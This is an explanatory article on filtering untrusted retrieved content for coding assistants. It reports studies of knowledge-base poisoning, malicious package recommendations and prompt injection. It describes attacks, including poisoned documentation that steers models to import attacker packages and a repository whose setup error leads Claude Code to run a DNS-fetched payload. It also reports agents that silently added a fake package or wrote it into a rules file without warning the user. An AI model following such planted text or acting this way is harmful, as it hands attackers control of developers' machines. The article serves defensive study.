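# Filtering untrusted retrieved content to prevent insecure code and unsafe advice from coding assistants

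## How does outside text reach a coding assistant's answer, and where can a filter act?

A coding assistant is a program, built on a large language model (LLM), that writes, edits and explains code at a developer's request. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Before answering, these assistants usually fetch relevant material, such as project files, library documentation, code from other projects or web pages, and give it to the model with the request. This is called retrieval-augmented code generation, and it means the model doesn't have to rely on its training alone to know how a particular library works. But a mistake on a stranger's web page, or malicious content planted there, can end up in the developer's program.

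A retrieval filter removes, edits or labels outside content before the model that writes the answer reads it. The filter can fail by letting a harmful document through or by withholding one that the developer needed.

### One request, from question to code

Suppose a developer types "write an endpoint that downloads a log file". (An endpoint is an address on a web server to which other programs send requests.) Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, use a log-file download as a worked example, and they describe the route from request to code in three steps:

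```
R = Retrieve(q, C, K)
E = Rerank(q, R, k)
y = LLM(q, E)
```

Here q is the query, the developer's request. C is the knowledge base, the collection of documents and code from which the system retrieves; in the experiments it held 12,053 code entries. The retriever returns R, the K entries that best match q. It usually finds them by embedding, in which a model turns the query and each entry into a list of numbers (1,024 in this set-up). Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the retriever picks the entries whose lists are closest to the query's.

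That comparison is fast but rough, because the system computed each entry's numbers before the query arrived. Many systems therefore add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and one candidate together and scores the pair. The re-ranker keeps the best k of the K candidates, which form E. The system pastes E into the prompt next to q, and the language model generates the code y. A retrieval filter F changes only the last line, to y = LLM(q, F(E)).

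Both scores in this pipeline measure relevance, not safety. Gadey and colleagues show two versions of the log-download function. The safe one takes a file name from the web request, passes it through a function that confines it to the log folder, and opens the file. The unsafe one replaces that function with one that only strips spaces from the ends of the name, so a caller can request files outside the folder. The two versions share a name, a purpose and nearly every line, so the relevance scores provide little basis for ranking the safe one higher.

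The source is the point where untrusted data enters a program (here, the file name in the web request), and the sink is the sensitive operation where that data can do harm (here, the call that opens the file). In the unsafe version, nothing stops the data from getting from the source to the sink. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard numbered list of types of software weakness, and MITRE's *CWE-22* is the entry for this type, path traversal. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the list, revises it from time to time; its *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 in October 2026. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, by contrast, identifies one publicly disclosed flaw in one product.

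### Where current assistants get their text

Real assistants draw on several sources at once, and some have no collection of text to search, although the C in the notation suggests a single collection.

An indexed knowledge base comes closest to the textbook picture. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search* describes a system that cuts the code into chunks such as functions, computes an embedding for each chunk and stores the results in a database. Cursor has since dropped this index. Its staff, answering Alphayellowcat's forum question *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, explained that models had become so good at exact-text search that the index no longer helped much. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) dates the matching change in Cursor's documentation to July 2026. A few months earlier, GitHub had added search by meaning to its coding agent. GitHub's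 *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that this cut task time by only 2% and left quality unchanged.

Without an index, an assistant searches the repository open on the developer's machine with tools such as grep, which prints every line that matches a pattern. Claude Code does this by default on macOS and Linux, according to Anthropic's documentation. This kind of search has no similarity score and no fixed K. Visual Studio Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* states that every match from a text search enters the conversation, even if the agent never opens the file it came from. Copilot also has two tools that search other repositories on GitHub, one by meaning and one by matching text.

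An open repository also contains work that isn't the developer's own. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan name two easily overlooked sources of outside text: dependencies and rules files. Rules files hold standing instructions for the assistant, and teams often copy them from elsewhere.

Documentation servers are a newer channel. They deliver library documentation on request through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between assistants and outside tools. Some are official, such as Microsoft's server for its Learn pages (Microsoft, 2026). Others are open, such as Context7, which serves documentation for many libraries. Shannon explains in *Quality and Safety in Context7* that anyone can submit a repository or website to the service.

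Coding assistants also differ in how they search the web. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces exposure to planted instructions but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Claude Code's search returns only titles and addresses. To read a page, Claude Code usually makes a separate model call, which reads the page and returns an answer to a specific question.

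The last place is stored memory. Copilot can keep facts about a repository, such as how it handles database connections, and reuse them in later sessions. GitHub notes that some of these facts come from pull requests (proposed changes) that the maintainers closed without accepting, so rejected text can still affect later answers.

A modern agent repeats the three steps. It searches, reads the results, and uses what it finds to shape its next query. A filter in such a system has to cover every channel and run on every result.

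### Three points where a check can act

**A filter can act when a document enters storage.** At that point it has the whole document, some record of where it came from, and plenty of time. It can run a static analyser, a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. The analyser could follow the file name through the log-download function and report that it reaches the file-opening call unchecked. Context7 also checks documents at this stage, but for planted instructions. Shannon describes a two-pass detector that aims to block dangerous submissions before they are stored, while letting harmless ones through.

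A check at storage time runs before the developer has asked for anything, so it can't account for how the code will be used. Code that opens any file the user names is normal in a tool that people run on their own computers, but it is a path-traversal flaw in a public web endpoint. The page may also change after the check. And when the assistant runs grep over live files, as Cursor now does, the search no longer goes through a semantic index where this check could run.

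Researchers have also done fairly little work on protecting the document store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works on retrieval systems of all kinds by where each attack or defence acts. Of 64 attack papers, 42 study attacks that plant content before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 defence papers deal mainly with protecting the store. Much of the published defence against planted documents therefore has to act later, though these counts don't cover deployed products.

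A retrieval filter acts **after retrieval and before generation**. It has the query and the handful of documents the model is about to read, so it can check whether a snippet is dangerous for the task at hand. With so few documents, it is also practical to use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to classify a document or a piece of code, for example as secure or vulnerable. Gadey and colleagues used one on generated code. Under its rules for path traversal, the judge checked whether user input reached a file operation without the program first resolving the path and restricting it to a permitted folder.

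Products already run checks at this point, mostly for other purposes. GitHub lets companies exclude specific content, and the system applies that policy to indexed material before passing it to Copilot Chat. Copilot's memory feature compares each stored fact with the current code and uses only the facts that still hold. Claude Code's page-reading call is closer to a security filter. Anthropic lists it among its safeguards against planted instructions, but concedes that no system is completely immune. Whether the call helps against bad code is less clear, because if the assistant requests a code sample from the page, any flaw in the sample may come through with the answer.

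A filter at this point runs before the model writes its answer. The model may ignore a bad example or fix it without saying so, so some documents the filter removes would have done no harm. The filter also works on fragments. When grep returns one line, the check that makes that line safe may be three lines higher or in another file. The developer is waiting for an answer, which limits how thorough the filter can be.

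At this stage, a system can add security guidance as well as remove documents. CodeGuarder, the framework in *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), retrieves secure code samples and notes on the causes of known flaws, and adds them to the prompt to offset any unsafe content the retriever found.

A check on the finished code, y, examines what will actually run and catches flaws wherever they came from. Models also write insecure code when no bad documents are involved, and a retrieval filter can't prevent those flaws. Gadey and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which 62.07% of C programs that models wrote from neutral prompts were vulnerable.

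But checking the finished code misses some harms. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Context7 that let attackers put instructions into a field the server passed on unsanitised. A coding agent that made a routine documentation request could then send the developer's credentials to the attacker and delete files. This would happen before there was any finished code to inspect, and that code might have nothing wrong with it. The flaw was in a custom-instructions feature, not in the documentation itself, which is a good reason to filter every channel.

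### Three kinds of bad content

**Honest but flawed code** is insecure by accident. A tutorial may skip input checks to stay short, or an old release of a real project may contain a hole that its maintainers later closed. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, put existing vulnerable code into a knowledge base and found that it made the generated code less secure. A filter can use code analysis to look for these flaws, since nobody has tried to hide them and they often follow patterns that static analysers detect.

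**Code made vulnerable on purpose** may be identical, line for line, to code made vulnerable by mistake, but somebody chose the flaw, matched it to a task that developers are likely to request, and planted it. A poisoned document is one that someone has planted or altered so that an assistant reading it gives a harmful answer. The 85 poisoned documents that Gadey and colleagues made also contain comments claiming protections that the code does not have. A filter therefore cannot count a reassuring comment as evidence of safety, and facts from outside the document, such as who published it, become relevant. An attacker can also adapt to the filter, while someone who makes an honest mistake does not, so a filter may well score higher on honest mistakes than on planted flaws.

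**Text that steers the model** need not contain any code. Prompt injection is text in outside content that the model treats as an instruction. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5-Codex warned that Codex can encounter such text in user-supplied code, websites, documentation and search results. A static analyser is of little use against it because an English sentence has no source or sink to trace. A detector for planted instructions, in turn, would miss the unsafe log-download function, which contains none. The detector also has to distinguish planted instructions from legitimate ones, since honest documentation is full of commands ("install this package", "set this variable") and a rules file consists of instructions to the assistant. This depends on whom an instruction serves, which the detector cannot determine from grammar alone.

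### How to count a filter's mistakes

Recall is the share of harmful documents that a filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags. When harmful documents are rare, even a filter with good recall and a low false positive rate can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a filter scans the knowledge base from *CodePoisonRAG* after 85 poisoned documents, 0.7% of the total, have been added to 12,053 benign ones. If it flags 68 poisoned documents (80% recall) and 603 benign ones (a 5% false positive rate), about nine in ten of the 671 flagged documents would be harmless.

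Two other measures describe the generated code rather than the documents. The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that contain a security flaw, whatever its origin. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended flaw or action appears in the output. Gadey and colleagues count an attempt only if the poisoned document also entered E.

Neither measure captures what the developer loses when a filter over-blocks, which means withholding harmless, useful content because it resembles something dangerous. The documents most at risk are hard benign examples, which are harmless but look dangerous. A typical one is a security guide that prints the unsafe log-download function beside the corrected one. A static analyser that scans the page will correctly report a path-traversal flaw, but the guide is among the most useful pages a developer writing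 that endpoint could read.

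## What insecure code and dangerous advice can retrieved pages carry?

A bad page can lead a developer to use vulnerable code, turn off a security protection on their computer, or install a package that a stranger controls. A filter can, at least in principle, detect a vulnerability from the code itself, but a harmful package may appear on the page only as a name.

### Code with a hole in it

Many classic weaknesses arise when a program passes untrusted text to a component that gives certain characters a special meaning, without keeping that text separate from the program's own commands. In SQL injection (CWE-89), the component is a database, which programs query in the language SQL.

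```python
# unsafe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# safe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

With the unsafe line, a visitor who types a quotation mark into the name field ends the quoted text early, and the database reads the rest of the input as SQL. With the safe line, the database receives the query and the name separately and never treats the name as a command. Both lines return the same rows for an ordinary name, so a developer who tests only with ordinary names won't notice the difference.

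Command injection (CWE-78) is the same mistake with the operating system's shell, the program that runs typed commands.

```python
# unsafe
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)

# safe
subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", "--", host])
```

A shell treats a semicolon as a separator between commands, so a "host name" that contains one can start a second program. The safe version runs ping directly, without a shell, and passes the host as a single argument. The two dashes stop ping from treating a host that begins with a dash as an option. Many good tutorials leave out the dashes, so a filter that rejected every tutorial without them would discard a lot of sound advice.

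Path traversal (CWE-22), the flaw in the log-download function, belongs to the same family. Its special characters are two dots and a slash, which move up one folder.

Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) is harder to spot on the page. Deserialization rebuilds an object that a program earlier saved as a string of bytes. Some formats, including Python's pickle, let those bytes specify code to run during the rebuilding, so a program that unpickles an untrusted file runs whatever code someone put there. The usual replacement is JSON, which holds only plain data such as numbers and text. But the line `pickle.loads(data)` looks the same whether `data` came from the internet or from a private cache that only the program can write, and a short snippet often doesn't show where `data` came from.

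A buffer overflow (CWE-120) occurs mostly in C and C++. The program copies input into a fixed block of memory without checking that it fits, and the excess overwrites the adjacent memory. This can crash the program or let an attacker run their own code. C's `strcpy` function, for example, copies until it reaches a zero byte, even if that takes it past the end of the block. Checking the length first prevents the overflow. Python and Java check these limits automatically, so a filter needs different rules for different languages.

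Weak cryptography and hard-coded secrets often involve no untrusted input, so tracing data from source to sink won't find them. An old tutorial may store passwords with MD5, a hash function so fast that someone who steals the database can test guesses very quickly. Current practice is to use a deliberately slow function such as Argon2. A hard-coded secret is a password or key written into the program's source, where anyone who can read the repository can see it. Documentation often shows keys in source code, usually as placeholders that developers then replace with real keys.

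Models can write insecure code without retrieving a bad page. Gadey and colleagues note that the C programs models wrote from neutral prompts often had memory-safety errors, hard-coded secrets or misused cryptography.

Before coding assistants, developers copied insecure code from web pages by hand, and researchers studied how often it ended up in programs. Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, the largest programming forum. They found such snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. Acar and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking For*, ran a laboratory study in which 54 Android developers wrote security-related code under time pressure. Developers who could use only Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those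 who could use only the official documentation, but they produced more code that worked. A filter that blocked forums might therefore make an assistant's code more secure but less likely to work.

In these studies, people chose each snippet themselves, so the results don't show how often an assistant would reproduce the same flaw. Later work by Lin and colleagues and by Gadey and colleagues tested that directly by putting vulnerable code into knowledge bases. Insecure forum code is in use, but the evidence that retrieval passes such flaws on to generated programs comes from experiments.

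### Advice that lowers a defence

Some harmful pages contain no flawed program but give an instruction that makes a legitimate error message go away.

Turning off certificate checks is the standard example of insecure advice. When a program connects to a server over HTTPS, it checks a certificate that ties the server to its name. The check often fails for ordinary reasons, such as an expired certificate or a company network that inspects traffic. A popular fix is to turn the check off, which in Python's requests library takes only `verify=False`. The program works again, but anyone who can intercept the connection can now read and alter the data sent over it. This hardly matters on a developer's own test server, but the line may remain when the program ships.

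Over-broad permissions are similarly appealing because they get rid of "permission denied" errors. The command `chmod 777` lets every account on a machine read, change and run a file, and a cloud access policy with an asterisk in both its action and resource fields allows every action on every resource.

Another common instruction is to download a script and pipe it into a shell, typically with `curl` and `bash`. The script runs before anyone has read it, and the address may later serve a different one. Respectable projects, including the Rust programming language, also install their software this way, so the pattern alone doesn't prove malice. Snyk, a security company, rates it a medium risk when it appears in a skill, a file of instructions that teaches an agent a task, and rates hard-coded secrets a high risk.

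Criminals have used this kind of advice outside the laboratory. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills aimed at users of the OpenClaw agent. A typical skill looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section included instructions for Mac users to copy an installation script from a web page into their terminal. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive and instructions to run the program inside.

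Advice can also become outdated. For years, `yaml.load(file)` was the ordinary way to read a settings file in Python. But it could also build arbitrary objects from the file's contents, which is unsafe deserialization, and the library's maintainers later required programmers to choose how much to allow. The old tutorials are still online. Their writers meant well and followed normal practice, and nothing in the code shows how old it is.

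Even a company's current, official documentation can contain a stale instruction. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms for llms.txt and llms-full.txt, files that websites publish for AI models to read. Of the 8,265 files they found, 120, each on a different site, pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published test packages that reported back when they ran. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen followed. The reports showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had been involved in the installations.

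Nobody had planted anything in those files, but whoever claimed the missing name first would have controlled what the agents installed. A filter that passed any page on the vendor's website would have let all 120 through.

### A package that a stranger controls

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a program imports. Developers install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and installing a package can run its code with the developer's permissions. An attacker who gets the name of a malicious package into a program therefore doesn't need to add a flaw to the surrounding code.

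In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested whether poisoned documentation could get a wrong package name into generated code. They added two kinds of text to ordinary code samples for popular libraries: a string of apparent gibberish that made the retriever rank the document higher, and a comment beside the import line recommending a similarly named package as safer or more reliable. They built knowledge bases for Python, Rust and JavaScript, had the system retrieve ten documents per request, and tested seven language models on requests they had not used to prepare the documents. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker's package appeared in an import statement.

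The attack success rate depended heavily on the library and the model. This table gives a selection.

| Library imitated | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python), "safe" in the name | 68% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| seaborn (Python), "malware" in the name | 53% | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| requests (Python), misspelled | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | 63% | 67% | 47% | 96% |
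| multer (JavaScript) | 10% | 12% | 14% | 14% |

The paper's summary reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. For matplotlib, only two of the seven models exceeded 50%, and one of them was the small model the researchers had used to choose the wording of the comments. Misspelled package names did badly, probably because models correct typing errors. More worryingly, a package with "malware" in its name got through about as often as those with more innocent names.

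The figures are hard to apply to a real assistant for two reasons. Ye and colleagues poisoned every relevant document that their preparatory requests retrieved, so in the matplotlib test about seven of the ten documents the model read were poisoned. That differs from reading one bad page among nine good ones, though in a separate test the attack started to become more effective once 3% of the matplotlib documents, or 0.01% of the whole database, were poisoned. Some of the tests also look very small. The seaborn results are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 requests per model.

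Ye and colleagues ran a static analyser on code that DeepSeek-V3 had generated for three of the libraries and found no significant difference in security issues between the poisoned and the clean knowledge base. This may be the most useful result for a filter, because the harm lay entirely in the package name. To catch it, a filter would have to extract package names from the documents and look them up.

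Ye and colleagues also misled GitHub Copilot in a demonstration, but they didn't measure a success rate on a real assistant. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a later experiment that did, with 240 runs of Claude Code in March 2026. The agent fetched integration guides for two financial services, Plaid and Stripe, through Context Hub, which supplies agents with documentation that volunteers write. The tester had altered local copies of the guides to require a package that didn't exist. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three models, added the package to the project in all 80 of its runs and never warned the user. Sonnet added it in 35 of 80 runs, sometimes after warning about it. Opus never added it, but in 15 of its 40 Stripe runs it wrote the package into the project's rules file, where later sessions would find it.

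The tester, Mickey Shmueli, develops a rival to Context Hub. He told the agent in its system prompt to follow the setup steps in the documentation, so some of its obedience was to him rather than to the page. Still, "follow the docs" is a normal request from a developer.

When Ye and colleagues wrote, they knew of no attack like theirs in the wild, but a similar one had already happened, using an online service instead of a package. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a fake interface to the Solana blockchain that sent developers' transactions to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it with blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. SC Media reports that at least five victims copied the malicious code into their own projects, and that some of them appeared to be using AI assistance. *Blockchain security firm warns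 of AI code poisoning risk* (Adejumo, CryptoSlate, 2024) reports that a trader who asked ChatGPT for help with a Solana trading bot in November 2024 lost $2,500 after it recommended a fraudulent interface. The article names ChatGPT's web search as the likely source of the recommendation, which would mean that retrieved content led to the loss.

#### Names that the model invents

A model can also recommend a nonexistent package that no page mentioned, which researchers call package hallucination. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates natural hallucination, where the model produces the name unprompted, from induced hallucination, where the request already contained it. ImportSnare resembles the induced kind, because the name was in the text the model read. A retrieval filter can't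 prevent the natural kind, because there is no document to remove.

Recent models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026, without retrieval, and later checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In 2024 the average had been 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering just one name. Few attackers seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

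Retrieval can raise or lower the rate of package hallucination. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small models in four programming languages. Supplying package information from the registry lowered the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Putting fabricated names in the prompt raised it by up to 45 percentage points. Those names were in the user's request, but names on a retrieved page end up in the same prompt.

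Checking that a package exists is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the package is the right one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined coding models that run on the developer's own machine. Its classifier marked 179 of 823 package recommendations as hallucinated, but about half of those were on PyPI. Some were lookalikes or squatted names, including "skimage", which is the correct name for importing the real library but not for installing it. The package to install is scikit-image.

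Retrieved text can also contain package names that an AI model invented. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced one such name, react-codeshift, which blends the names of two real tools, to 47 AI-written skills published in October 2025, apparently without review. By January 2026, people had copied the instruction to run it into 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and then saw one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the skills. No one was harmed, but by then the name was in documents that a filter could have checked.

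### A payload that no document contains

The attacks described so far all leave something on the page, even if it is only a name. In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which looks for security flaws in AI systems, published *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), a demonstration in which the harmful part appeared in no file. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get a freshly copied repository running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the requirements and hit an error, whose message named a command that would finish the setup. The agent ran the command, which started a script that fetched what looked like a configuration value from the internet's domain name system (DNS) and executed it as a command. That gave the attacker remote control of the machine, with the developer's own permissions and access to any passwords or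 keys stored in the environment.

Hall and Engelbrecht report a single demonstration, not a success rate, and it worked only because the agent had permission to run commands. But it shows a limit on what any filter that reads documents can catch. The filter could have read every file in the repository without finding the payload, which was in a DNS record. The attacker could change that record at any time, so a clean scan would not show that the repository was safe to use later.

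Real packages have worked in a similar way. Koi Security uncovered PhantomRaven, a set of npm packages whose published code only printed a greeting. Each package listed a dependency at an outside web address, and npm fetched the working code from there during installation. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more, many under names that a developer or a model might guess. The code collected email addresses and details of the victim's build systems. Soon after their report, the packages' author stopped the data collection in all 88 by changing the outside servers, without publishing an update on npm. The author could just as easily have made the code more harmful this way, but later told Misal and Raj that the aim had been to show companies that they were vulnerable.

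The payload in the 0DIN attack was invisible, but the setup script contained a readable line that fetched a value and ran it. The 0DIN researchers therefore overstate slightly when they write that no scanner would ever catch the attack. A filter could flag every instruction of that form, but it would also flag the official Rust installer and many other legitimate ones, and it still couldn't determine what the address would deliver when the agent fetched from it. Hall and Engelbrecht would put the check at the moment of execution, with the agent showing the developer what a setup command is about to run, including the contents of any script and whatever that script fetches.

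## How much does a vulnerable retrieved example change the code that is generated?

The effect depends mostly on how closely the example matches the request. If the retrieved example is a vulnerable version of the function the developer wants, the model will often copy the flaw. An example that solves a different problem makes little difference.

### One vulnerable example among 12,053 safe ones

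*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* measures the effect using safe and unsafe versions of the same code. Both versions come from ReposVul, a collection of real flaws that software projects later fixed. The study used 12,053 functions (6,956 in C, 2,810 in Java, 1,777 in Python and 510 in C++) with 236 types of weakness. Each function had a short description of what it does, which served as the developer's request. Where the code had no suitable comment, a language model wrote the description from the fixed version.

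The clean knowledge base held only the fixed versions. Lin and colleagues then added vulnerable code under two assumptions about the attacker. In the first, the attacker knows the request and adds one to nine vulnerable functions that match it. In the second, the attacker doesn't know the request and has to add vulnerable versions of common kinds of code, hoping that someone requests one of those kinds.

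GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, CodeLlama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B wrote the code. In the main test, each model read one retrieved example per request. The two retrievers were BM25, which ranks code by the words it shares with the request, and Jina, a dense retriever that compares embeddings. An LLM judge decided whether the generated code was vulnerable. The table shows the vulnerability rates before and after an attacker who knew the request added a single document.

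| Model | Jina, clean | Jina, one poisoned | BM25, clean | BM25, one poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |

The first document did most of the damage. With nine, CodeLlama's rate under Jina reached only 53% and GPT-4o's only 47%.

Retrieving a vulnerable example barely changed how closely the generated code resembled the safe reference code. On a text-similarity scale from 0 to 1, CodeLlama's score fell from 0.77 to 0.75 and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.75. This is not very surprising, since a security fix may change only a line or two, but a developer skimming the code for obvious problems would have little to notice.

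Attackers who didn't know the request needed far more documents. Adding about 2,400 vulnerable functions, equal to 20% of the knowledge base, modestly raised CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable code with the Jina retriever, from 29% to 36%. It took 9,642 functions to reach 47%, roughly the rate that one well-matched document had produced. This test also more closely resembles retrieval of honest but flawed code, because a large archive might well contain many insecure functions that nobody wrote as an attack.

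With Jina as the retriever and five poisoned documents for each request, the average rate of vulnerable code rose from 46% to 49% when the models were given three examples instead of one. Some of the extra examples were also vulnerable.

When the attacker knew the request and the system used Jina, the programming language mattered little, with average vulnerability rates between 45% and 47% in all four languages. The type of weakness mattered more. Among requests where the model was given a vulnerable example, 69% of the outputs were flawed when the weakness was path traversal, 62% for SQL injection and 50% for unsafe deserialization. The rate was highest, at 79%, for cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a website acts on a request from a logged-in user's browser without checking that the user meant to send it. Lin and colleagues suggest checking knowledge bases for such types first.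 That may be sensible, but these figures are not compared with results obtained without vulnerable examples, and models may be bad at preventing request forgery whatever examples they are given.

### Why the better retriever did more harm

Jina ranked the right function first for 79% of requests, compared with 14% for BM25. With a clean knowledge base, this better retrieval brought CodeLlama's output much closer to the reference code, with a similarity score of 0.77 under Jina and 0.17 under BM25.

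When the knowledge base also contains a vulnerable version of the right function, even a good retriever cannot pick out the safe one by relevance, as with the two log-download functions. After the attacker added one document, Jina returned a vulnerable example for 38% of requests. That is about half of 79%, as you would expect if Jina usually found the right function and then picked one of the two versions at random. BM25 returned a vulnerable example for only 5%, mostly because it seldom found the right function. Random selection would also explain why further documents added so little, since they were presumably vulnerable versions of other functions and rarely ranked first.

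If the 62% of requests in which CodeLlama read no vulnerable example produced the same code as before, its whole 19-point rise came from the other 38%, and the rate among those rose by about 50 points. This rough estimate is probably too high. With BM25 and five poisoned documents, Llama 3's rate rose by 9 points although only 6% of its examples were vulnerable, so something besides the examples must have affected the results. The scoring may also have widened the gap between poisoned and clean runs. The judge looked for the flaw associated with the requested function and for the flaws in any vulnerable example the model had read, so it checked for more flaws in some poisoned runs than in the matching clean runs.

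Returning vulnerable code more often only partly explains why Jina did more harm than BM25. When Lin and colleagues added a vulnerable function for every safe one, Jina and BM25 returned vulnerable examples about equally often (42% and 43%), but the average vulnerability rate rose by 22 points with Jina and 15 with BM25. A model seems to copy more from an example that fits the task, including its flaws.

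The same pattern appears when the results are grouped by how similar the example was to the request. This table combines the results for both retrievers and all four models in the cases where the attacker knew the request.

| Similarity of example to request | Share of examples that were vulnerable | Vulnerability rate of generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 20–40% | 9% | 32% |
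| 40–60% | 14% | 35% |
| 60–80% | 28% | 42% |
| 80–100% | 42% | 53% |

(The study's prose gives 26% and 55% for the first and last rates, but its table has the figures above.)

The experiment's design causes part of this trend. The same embedding model picked the vulnerable examples and measured similarity, so those examples tend to have high similarity scores. The last column therefore rises partly because models copy close matches and partly because close matches were more often poisoned.

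A system could lower its risk by retrieving less relevant code, but then the code would also be less useful. Lin and colleagues propose a milder version for future work, in which the system takes the second-best match or picks at random from the best few. I expect this would help little in their set-up, because the second-best match may well be the other version of the same function. The system would then still have about an even chance of retrieving the vulnerable version.

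### Documents written for one request

The vulnerable functions in that study already existed, and some fitted the request only loosely. *CodePoisonRAG* instead used 85 poisoned documents, each made to fit one request. The documents, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covered ten types of weakness. Gadey and colleagues added them to the same safe functions, for a total of 12,138 entries, and the model read three entries per request.

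All 85 poisoned documents reached the model. The attack succeeded 79 times (93%) with CodeLlama 13B and 68 times (80%) each with Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. Rewording the requests made almost no difference. The system still retrieved every document, and CodeLlama still produced 78 flawed programs.

Perfect retrieval is to be expected here, because each request described the function in its poisoned document. When Gadey and colleagues used 50 tasks from a separate security benchmark, which were not written to match the poisoned documents, a poisoned document reached the model in only eight. Six of those eight outputs were flawed, or 6 of the 50 tasks. Some of the six might have been flawed even without the poisoned document.

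The comments that falsely described the code as safe made very little difference. CodeLlama reproduced the intended flaw in 79 cases with them and 77 without them. A filter that removed only the comments would therefore have prevented almost none of these flaws in this test.

The most useful comparison replaced each poisoned document with a safe counterpart. CodeLlama still produced the weakness in question in 25 of 85 programs, or 29%. The overall figure hides large differences between types:

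- In C, which covered buffer overflows and other faulty input handling, all 20 programs were flawed with poisoned documents and only one with safe ones.
- For cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where a web page includes a visitor's text in a form that a browser may run as code, all ten were flawed with poisoned documents, but so were six with safe ones.
- For unsafe deserialization, the count was five of ten with poisoned documents and three of ten with safe ones.

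A filter could have prevented nearly all the flaws in C but fewer than half of the cross-site scripting flaws, most of which CodeLlama produced even without a vulnerable retrieved example.

These rates also depend on which LLM judges the code. Gadey and colleagues had a second LLM judge score Qwen's 85 outputs, and it rated all of them vulnerable, compared with 68 for the first. The gap between 25 and 79 makes the direction of the result hard to doubt, but the exact percentages are less reliable than they look.

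### Do newer models copy less?

Most of the models in both studies were small, old or both. The only large one was GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gadey and colleagues turned off the reasoning that newer models do before answering. Some recent work, such as *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), which tests insecure instructions in code comments, excludes closed and frontier models.

The best evidence on the most capable models available comes from Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They tested agents that search a repository for themselves, using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. To find flaws, they ran an attack on the finished program and saw whether it worked, rather than relying on a judge.

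In their main experiment, the researchers took 20 places in five real C and C++ projects, including the video tool FFmpeg, where a memory flaw had once existed. They deleted the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure or mostly insecure. Each model tried every task five times per version, for 100 attempts at each version.

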